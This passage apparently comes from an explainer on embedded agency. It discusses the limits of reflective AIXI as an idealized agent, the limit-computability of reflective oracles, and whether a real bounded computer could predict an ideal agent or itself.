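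Reflective AIXI solves the problem of self-reference, but it has unlimited computing power and knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this its main limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. Demski and Garrabrant defend the study of agents that nobody could build, as long as the idealization keeps whatever makes the real problem hard. This idealization leaves out part of what makes Emmy's problem hard, which is that she has to fit inside her world.

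Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converge on the oracle's answers, although it can never determine how close its guesses are. A real computer could run that program for only a limited time. Whatever the computer did would be a computable strategy, so an ideal agent with a reflective oracle could learn to predict it. The theorems don't establish whether the computer could learn to predict the ideal agent, or itself.
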